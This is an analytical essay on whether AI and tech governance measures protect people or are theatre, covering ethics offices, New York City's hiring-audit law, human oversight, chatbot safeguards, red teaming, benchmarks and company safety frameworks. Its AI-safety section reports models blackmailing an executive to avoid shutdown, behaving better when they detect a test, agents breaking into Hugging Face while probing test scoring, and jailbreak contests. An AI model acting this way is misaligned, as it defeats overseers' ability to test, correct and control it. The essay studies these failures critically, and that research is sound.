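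A 2018 experiment suggests that a code of ethics may not change people's decisions even when they have just read it. Andrew McNamara and his colleagues asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers what they would do in 11 imaginary situations. The researchers told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. According to Open Future, this group's answers did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. But nobody stood to lose a job or a bonus over their answers, so the result doesn't rule out that a code would have an effect if managers enforced it.

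An ethics office could enforce a set of AI principles if it had power. Biddle and colleagues say that an office has power when it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is so central that closing it would quickly disrupt other people's work. They contrast this with the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year to give advice that Google's developers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership. The council probably wouldn't have protected anyone, and given the strength of the protest, it may not have reassured many people either.

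To tell a serious office from a symbolic one, Biddle and colleagues suggest that journalists, regulators and other investigators ask questions such as these:

- Do any projects need the office's approval?
- Has the office ever refused a project or demanded substantial changes?
- Do other departments consistently follow its rules?
- What would go wrong for the organisation if the office closed?

If an ethics office has refused a project, that is good evidence that it has power. A record without refusals is harder to interpret, because the office may deter engineers from submitting projects they expect it to reject. An investigator could look for this by comparing early plans with finished products, or by asking engineers what they had given up, but outsiders can't do either without the company's help. If a company advertises its ethics office but won't say whether the office can stop a project,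 outsiders have some reason to doubt that it can.

An office can have power and still fail to protect people. It may have too few staff to monitor a large company, or it may waive its own reviews whenever a deadline is close. Executives may use the office to cover up misconduct. Biddle and colleagues accept that the office has power in all these cases and that the company may still be ethics washing.

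They also consider an office that only puts up posters about social responsibility. They call it performative, though they grant that a poster might make a researcher think of a harm she would have overlooked. By the effect definition, the office would stop being theatre if its posters prevented enough harm, which seems unlikely but is possible.

### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tools.

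The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators' rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, is that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the audit results. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but the audit law relies on publicity. Applicants who read a bad audit could apply elsewhere, and employers who want to avoid embarrassment could choose a fairer tool.

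This can work only if employers publish their audits. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers in the months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these criteria, and only one of two companies using identical software may need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where there is no audit report and outsiders can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or falls outside it.

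An employer whose tool looks biased also has a reason not to publish its audit. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may advise companies that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing the evidence. If companies follow that advice, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

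Even the published audits are hard to rely on. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, some applicants' race or sex was missing, which can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and rejects another 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. The published ratio is 1.0. If all 50 unrecorded people were women, the true rate for women is 50 in 150 and the ratio is 0.67.

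For the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

When an employer has too few records of real applicants, the law allows the audit to use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Such an audit can't show whether the tool discriminates, since the tool never assessed anybody. An employer may also use an audit based on other companies' applicants, although its passing score might differ from theirs.

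New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city agency had trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), RiskTemplate's guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for a firm that sells the audits the law requires.

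The law did reassure some people. When it took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", though the law has never required this. A software seller claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases". Applicants often don't know that a tool is screening them, so the audit can hardly make them feel safer.

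Researchers have not established whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. Some employers may have dropped biased tools to avoid an embarrassing audit, and they would not appear in a count of published reports. To find out, researchers would need hiring records from before and after July 2023 in New York and similar cities.

### Humans who check the machine

A New York employer can avoid the audit because the law doesn't apply when human managers play the predominant role in the decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. That exemption makes sense if managers notice and correct the tool's mistakes.

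In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms used by governments. He concluded from the evidence that people often can't do this. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. He argued that the policies therefore give officials a false sense of security about using faulty algorithms, and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm.

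Newer experiments mostly support the first part of his argument. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and her colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Professional recruiters might have been more careful than these members of the public. But an employer whose managers behaved this way could still truthfully say that a human had made every decision.

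Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but perhaps not enough. In a German experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced gave the correct rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and in about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

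A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct decisions. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these mistakes but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions. She has removed 50 errors and added 45, so 95 remain. If the algorithm improves until it makes only 50 mistakes, the same reviewer removes 25 and adds about 47, which leaves about 72 errors, more than the algorithm would make without her.

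Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2024 review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they weren't.

Human oversight can protect people if the reviewer has information that the algorithm lacks, has time to look into each case and can overrule the algorithm without getting into trouble. For example, a benefits officer who telephones a claimant may learn that the system has mixed up his records with his brother's, but an officer who has to approve 200 decisions an hour has no time to call.

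Human review may also serve purposes other than accuracy. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027, requires human involvement in firing and disciplinary decisions. It also gives workers a human contact when their employer has relied mainly on software, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. A fired worker may value the chance to argue with a person. Whether that person ever changes the decision is a separate question, which the share of successful appeals would help answer.

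Green proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They could do this cheaply by adding known errors to a reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches, as covert testers do at airports. They would also have to count the correct decisions she overturns.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs designed to talk like a friend or partner. Maeda and Buening (2026) argue in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* that the safeguards on these chatbots may increase harm. The human-like features that comfort users also keep them talking, which earns the company money. The harm builds up as users become more attached, which Maeda and Buening call "harm creep". Efforts to make the chatbot safer can give it a kinder, more principled personality, which may deepen the attachment. They call the result "safety theater" because the company appears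 to have acted while leaving users responsible for what happens to them.

Maeda and Buening say that safeguards may reinforce the harm, which is a stronger charge than saying they do nothing. For example, a chatbot that patiently answers a lonely man's complaints may improve his evening, but he may also stop phoning his sister. Experiments are needed to find out how often safeguards have this effect.

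Some chatbot safeguards probably protect users better than others. New York State requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Most users know this already, so the reminder may not affect their attachment much. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build a simple chatbot, yet she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. New York also requires the companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A referral could save someone's life even if it did nothing to reduce their dependence on the chatbot.

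Companies could test these safeguards much more easily than an airport can test a defence against terrorism. They could give a safeguard to a random half of their many users, record how long each half spends talking, and survey both halves about loneliness and contact with other people. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people who used different versions of ChatGPT, so such experiments are practical. Suicides are too rare to measure in a trial of that size, but researchers could at least check whether people contacted the crisis service.

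### Can weak governance be worse than none?

Some critics argue that measures like these leave people worse off than doing nothing would. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, write that ethics as large technology companies use it "does worse than nothing". Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, say that ethical codes and advisory boards without enforcement powers become "guardrail theater". They worry that half measures give the impression that lawmakers have done enough.

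Floridi makes this argument in the most detail. Between 2023 and 2026, governments signed declarations on AI at summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the declarations included any means of enforcement. He thinks they lead people who don't follow the subject to assume that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know better, he argues, but they use up their time on advisory panels, and when they demand a binding law, officials reply that the work is already under way.

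The argument depends on how much protection people lose when a stronger law becomes less likely. Suppose a weak audit law prevents 1% of discriminatory rejections and a strong law would prevent 20%. If the weak law makes the strong one more than five percentage points less likely, it does more harm than good, because 5% of 20% is 1%. If it makes the strong law more likely, it does more good than its direct effect alone.

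Experiments on environmental policy show that weak measures can reduce support for stronger ones. In 2019 Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz reported that modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The same year, David Hagmann and his colleagues found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a small "nudge" towards green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that a weak measure does less damage if its promoters are honest about its limits. Neither study was about AI, and answers in an experiment may not predict how people vote.

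Floridi's examples are less persuasive. He cites Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, as a case where ethical principles existed but protected nobody. But Australia published its national AI ethics principles in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began. He also cites research by Oona Hathaway, which found that ratifying human rights treaties can be associated with worse human rights. He calls that finding contested, and governments with bad records may ratify treaties to improve their image.

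The usual reply is that weak measures can be a first step. Floridi accepts this in some cases, since decades of non-binding guidelines on data protection shaped the European Union's binding privacy law. He gives four signs that a declaration may lead somewhere:

- It has an expiry date or a scheduled review.
- It describes itself as preparation for a binding rule, with a timetable.
- It gives particular duties to named parties.
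- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

In his view, the summit declarations mostly fail this test.

From 2004 to 2019, technology companies produced one voluntary code or advisory council after another. Floridi, who advised several of these initiatives, says that none really changed how top executives behaved. The European Union then passed binding laws. A critic can say that the voluntary codes delayed those laws by 15 years, while a defender can say that the codes' failure persuaded lawmakers to act.

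Events since Local Law 144 are just as ambiguous. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York State added a similar principle to its general discrimination law in December 2025, so ignoring a bad audit may now be riskier for employers. But Illinois had regulated AI in video interviews before New York City acted, and might have passed its new law without Local Law 144.

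Colorado, by contrast, replaced a broad AI law with a more limited one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect (National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026)). This shows that laws don't always get stronger, but it isn't good evidence that weak measures make the public complacent, because xAI had sued to block the original law and the federal government had joined the case.

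Better evidence could come from an experiment like the environmental ones. Researchers could tell some people about Local Law 144, either accurately or in the words of a software seller's advertisement, and then ask everyone whether they would support a ban on biased hiring tools. They could also compare states where a weak AI law narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed. If the states that passed weak laws adopted strong ones sooner, that would support the first-step reply. Floridi describes a similar test for declarations, saying he would be wrong if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The state comparison could take many years to give a clear answer, because there are only 50 states and there have been few close votes on AI so far.

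## AI safety measures: red teaming, evaluations and company frameworks

AI developers test models before release, often by attacking them (red teaming), and publish policies on what they will do if the tests go badly. Some of these measures are meant to prevent harms that have never happened, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon capable of killing thousands, or developers losing control of a system. Researchers can't count cases of these harms as they can count the people rejected by hiring software.

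### Where the comparison with airports and clinics fails

Nobody knows the base rate of an AI catastrophe. Stewart and Mueller calculate how often terrorists would have to attack for a security measure to pay for itself, and readers can compare the answer with decades of actual attacks. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and testing can't substitute for one. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate on similar tasks is probably below 0.3%. But at that rate, a model that does 10 million such tasks a day could still fail 30,000 times.

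A controlled trial is also impossible for the gravest harms, because a disaster that affects everyone leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Similarly, if airport screeners recognised the tester in a covert test, they would search him more carefully than usual, and the airport would look safer than it is.

AI safeguards are in one respect easier to test than airport security, because developers can copy a model and run the same attack on it thousands of times, with and without a safeguard. These tests can precisely measure the safeguard's effect on those attacks, but not how closely the attacks resemble what real attackers will try. For the gravest harms, therefore, often all anyone can say is that a measure's benefit is unproven.

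### Red teaming

Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find its faults. The American military was using the term by the 1960s, when its red teams played the part of the Soviet Union. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times and directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for it.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research literature and examined six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises varied widely. Some teams were experts in fields such as national security, some were crowdworkers, and some were language models attacking other language models. A few exercises looked for a particular danger, but more looked for anything "harmful".

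Vague goals and short deadlines led to patchy coverage. Some testers kept attacking a model in the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there, so harder areas may have gone untested. Companies also had no common standard for reporting what they found. Examples of harmful behaviour were published from only three of the six exercises, and a full set of 38,961 attacks from only one.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater", though they didn't reject the practice itself. They had only public documents and acknowledged that companies may red-team effectively in private. Their evidence shows that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the exercises protected anyone, so it doesn't settle whether they were theatre by the effect definition. The label fits better when an official tells the public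 that a model is safe because someone red-teamed it.

They also drew up a list of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise. Beforehand, the organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, against which threat, and how much risk they would accept. During the exercise, the testers' time, computing power and access should be comparable to a real attacker's. Afterwards, someone has to fix the faults and check that the fixes work, because finding faults does not by itself protect anyone.

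The number of faults a team finds also means little without a rough estimate of how many remain. A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations can provide one. Suppose one red team finds 40 faults and a second, working independently, finds 30, including 12 the first team also found. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 faults, or 30%, so it probably found about 30% of all the faults, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 58, so about 42 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams concentrated on the easiest faults, as some of the testers in the 2024 study did.

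Some more recent exercises have measured protection directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. The researchers ran 10,000 computer-written attacks against a model with and without the filters. The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the filters, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

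These filters clearly provide real protection against that kind of attack, but it is much less certain how many weapons they prevent. Most people who ask a dangerous question would never build anything, and someone determined may turn to another company's model or one that anybody can download. This is displacement again, and Anthropic can't measure it by testing its own model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger public contest with less comforting results. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to break their developers' rules. The contest covered 22 leading models, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers published these failures, which gave customers good reason to trust the agents less, so the contest is unlikely to have been meant as a show of safety.

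### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A rising score can mislead if it would have risen without any safety work. Researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting work as progress on safety when it does not reduce an AI system's dangers. Unlike ethics washing, which concerns principles and boards, safetywashing concerns technical research.

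Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to detect such benchmarks:

1. Collect the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
2. Combine these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. A single score accounted for about three-quarters of it.
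3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for a well-known test of truthfulness and another of ethical knowledge. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to deliberate attacks correlated much less with capability. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

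How researchers score a property can also affect whether the score tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, tracked capability strongly because it also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. A measure of calibration error alone did not track capability strongly.

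A benchmark may still measure something useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes, for example, may well give safer medical advice. But if the improvement came from making the model bigger, the company would have had it without any safety research, so by the definition of real protection, the research deserves no credit for it. Capable models also tend to come from rich companies, which can afford more safety work, so some of the correlation may reflect that work. To isolate the effect of a safety method, a company could train two versions of the same model, one with the method and one without.

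A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, since a test that gave random scores would be unrelated to both capability and safety. Later work suggests that poor measurement is common. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. If one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 82%, the gap could easily be due to chance, but a company could still advertise it as an improvement in safety.

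### Models that recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) is among the best-known studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. But the researchers asked the question directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act differently if it does.

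At least one model has acted differently when it thought it was probably being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut them down, and gave them the means to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Its belief may not explain the whole difference, since whatever made some runs seem real could also have made blackmail more likely.

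By early 2026 the problem was affecting tests of new models. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. Reporting only the lack of flagrant misbehaviour would have reassured people more than the tests justified.

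Evaluation awareness makes a clean test result less informative. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Their test exposes such an objective 90% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then reduces the chance to about 1%. But if the model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes the objective only 18% of the time, and a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%. If the model always recognises the test, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%.

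In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments on AI. They argue that many presume evidence of things that behavioural tests cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Such evidence requires more access to a model than independent testers have, a difference they call the "audit gap".

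They don't claim that current testing is fraudulent, and they think it is often adequate for narrower questions. If a model writes working malware during a test, testers know it can do so. They can also measure whether it treats black and white applicants differently. It is harder to prove that something is absent when the model might conceal it.

A company can often comply with these laws without proving that its models have no hidden aims. California's SB-53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish between what satisfies a law and what an outsider could verify. The risk of theatre is that voters hear that a company has complied and assume that somebody has checked its models for hidden aims.

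The paper's remedy is to give independent testers access to a model's internal workings. It cites research in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with a false positive rate of 1%. But if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The paper also concedes that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

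Tests can also do harm, as a biopsy can. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The harm counts against whatever protection the testing gave, but the attack also revealed a danger that a gentler test might have missed.

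### What companies promise in advance

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks, but six others that had made the promise, including the French company Mistral, had not.

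*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The "peer ceiling" below is the score a company would get if it copied the best of the twelve companies' policies on each criterion.

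| | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. Almost no framework described a way to discover kinds of danger the company hadn't already thought of. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks were likely, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The peer ceiling is a fairer standard because it counts only policies that at least one AI company has already adopted.

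These scores measure only what companies wrote. A company with a vague public document would get a low grade even if its private rules were strict. One that promised a great deal would get a high grade even if it ignored its promises, and a company could still earn points for having danger thresholds that were set far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

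xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set limits for dangerous capabilities in its draft framework. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained specific limits. xAI may have had a good technical reason for removing them, but without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it was fixing flawed limits or lowering its safety standards.

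Frameworks matter more now that laws refer to them. Under SB-53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague, because a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break. The European Union's code of practice lessens this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

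Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better as planning tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. On that view, a framework could protect people by prompting a company's staff to run a test they would otherwise skip. It becomes theatre if it changes nothing in the company but leads legislators to think they needn't act.

### A dropped pledge and a shelved model

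In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that had ranked highest with one that dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old policy affected some of Anthropic's decisions before the company dropped the pledge. In May 2025 it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. A critic could still say the pledge was always theatre, since Anthropic dropped it before it became much of a burden, but the company may have dropped it because it expected to have to honour it.

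The condition about competitors rests on the idea that if one company stops, the danger may only shift to a less careful rival that carries on. That is plausible when the rival is close behind, but every company in a close race can make the same argument, and then none of them stops. Whether the change made people less safe depends on whether Anthropic would really have paused and what its rivals would have done, neither of which can be observed. The change did at least make the promise more honest. Keeping the pledge while planning to ignore it would have been closer to theatre.

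In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The tests protected the public because they led OpenAI to withhold a model with a known fault, at considerable cost to the company.

One case doesn't show how many faults OpenAI's tests miss, though, just as one confiscated gun doesn't show how many guns get past airport screeners. Other pressures may also have contributed to the decision to cancel the release. In the same week, a legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Cancelling a release also doesn't protect people from harm during internal tests, such as the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

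Anthropic's framework had scored 34% and OpenAI's 33%. Nobody could have predicted from those scores that one company would drop its pledge to pause while the other held back a finished model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

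- Internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and faults get fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

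Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

Many critics focused on what the pledge left out. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall said it let companies define safety on their own terms, and the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted that it left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, according to Nautilus. The Guardian, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *When it comes to AI, it's a jungle out there*, observed that companies appeared free to choose their evaluators and decide whether to publish the results. Khanna (2026), a congressman representing part of Silicon Valley, objected that Mark Zuckerberg had drafted the pledge and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes.

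Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the most specific criticism. The accord doesn't say who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls, agree to test only a few of them, and report favourably on those few. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who can perform them, but the accord's text does leave both points open.

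Common Dreams reports that Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start". In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology. When he made this prediction about how protected people would feel, no company had yet hired an auditor under the accord.

National Law Review offers a better defence. Banks and public companies have long used internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Detailed technical rules in law could soon become outdated, whereas an auditor can adapt. The comparison is fair up to a point, but accounting standards and the law specify what a financial auditor must check and who may do it.

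The industry might write such standards itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The accord commits the companies only to meeting regularly to work on standards.

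Khanna also complained that the accord had no timeline, which was true when he wrote in early October. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have its board committee review whether it was complying with the accord.

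Oddly, the auditors were to start up to a month before the companies had to have minimum standards to audit against. An auditor who arrives early can help identify weak standards, but one who helps write them will later be judging her own work, which is part of what Desai warned about.

The accord looks better after December than before when judged by Floridi's four signs that a declaration may lead to action. It now has a scheduled review, and it gives duties to named companies. The reporting it requires is only internal. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in binding rules over time, but gives no timetable.

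Nobody seems to have measured whether the accord reassured the public, and the mockery it received suggests that many commentators were not reassured. Its protective value was also unproven in early December, before the first deadlines had passed. The most informative evidence would be an auditor's finding that led a company to delay or change a model it would otherwise have released. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish such findings, so the public might never hear of one.
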